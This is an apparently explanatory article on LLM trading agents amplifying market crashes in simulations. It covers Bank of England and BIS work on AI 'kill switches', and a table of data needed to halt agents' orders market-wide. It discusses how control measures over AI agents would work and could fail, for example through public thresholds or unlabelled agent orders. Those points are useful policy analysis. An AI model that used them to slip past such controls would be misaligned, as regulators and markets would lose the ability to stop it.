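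The value traders are another weak point. They always know what the stock is worth, never run out of money and never stop buying. Real buyers may stop buying in a panic, which would make crashes worse, or buy heavily at a low price, which would make them milder. The price also comes from a formula, without actual buy and sell orders. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated market in which LLM agents trade through a persistent order book, with limit orders and partial fills. Repeating the crash experiment in a market like that would show what happens when the waiting buy orders run out.

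Wang and Saxena chose the thresholds themselves. The 3% loss limit matches the loss at which they had measured how the models behave when a position is at a loss, which was when DeepSeek was most inclined to sell. A 6% limit would presumably let the agents sell for longer. Every agent in the main tests has the same controls, but a real market would contain many agents without any. The experiment doesn't show how many uncontrolled agents it would take to undo the benefit.

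### The Bank of England and a switch for the whole market

If owners have little reason to consider the whole market, a regulator might do it for them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this possibility in her speech *Agents of change* at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

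One question for the Bank's research is whether markets need a guardrail, like an exchange's circuit breaker, that would restrict or halt all trading if AI models malfunctioned and caused a "market meltdown". Two other questions are whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The speech doesn't propose a switch, identify an operator or give a date.

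In the speech, Breeden mentioned a market meltdown only as the condition under which a guardrail would act. Wang and Saxena make this sound more definite by citing the speech as a public warning that AI agents could trigger a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* is closer to the text, since the Bank is exploring such switches.

The speech still marks a change of tone, which Seers (2026) reported as a departure from years of insistence that existing rules were sufficient. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analyses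 and simulations, with a focus on herding.

The main simulation work is a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced it on 4 June. The project will have LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, it also aims to study effects under stress and possible interventions, and will produce a proof-of-concept report.

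In late August, BIS still described the project as ongoing and had listed no results. The project focuses on portfolio allocation, so it may be of limited help in designing a switch, which would have to act within minutes or seconds.

In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena.

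### What data a market-wide switch would need

An exchange can halt all trading in a stock based on its price alone, but the halt also shuts out the buyers who would end the crash. In the simulation, the fast path works partly because it freezes the agents while the value traders keep buying. To do the same, a market-wide switch would need a way to distinguish AI agents' orders from everyone else's.

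| Data | Purpose | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each order sent by an AI agent | To stop agents and let people trade | The broker, if the agent uses its agent interface |
| The agent's identity and its owner | To find the same agent at several brokers | Each broker, for its own customers |
| The model, its version and its news sources | To find agents likely to react alike | The owner or the agent's developer |
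| Positions, waiting orders and stop-losses | To estimate how many shares could still come up for sale | The broker, and the owner's supervisor for stops it runs itself |
| The time of each order and of the prices behind it | To separate a shared reaction to news from a chain of sales | The agent's software |
| Confirmation that each agent has stopped | To know whether the switch worked | The broker |

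EU trading firms must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but private owners of agents don't have to. An agent that places orders through an ordinary trading interface, or by operating the broker's website, may look like a person. Wang and Saxena point to proposals for agent identifiers, activity logs and verifiable records of who has authorised an agent to act. They consider revoking an agent's authority across every service before a market cascade is over to be an open problem.

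The switch could also do harm by freezing agents that are buying, as Gemini's do after a fall, or by stopping an agent halfway through a hedge. If its threshold were public, traders might sell before the price reached it. If it left stop-losses active, it could fail as the fast path did in the simulation.

A broker could begin on a smaller scale, because it can already see its customers' positions and the orders that arrive through its agent interface. If a stock fell sharply, the broker could freeze all agent orders in that stock but not orders from people. It should then release the agents at different times, because agents with 240-second rounds that all restarted in the same second would send their next orders together four minutes later.
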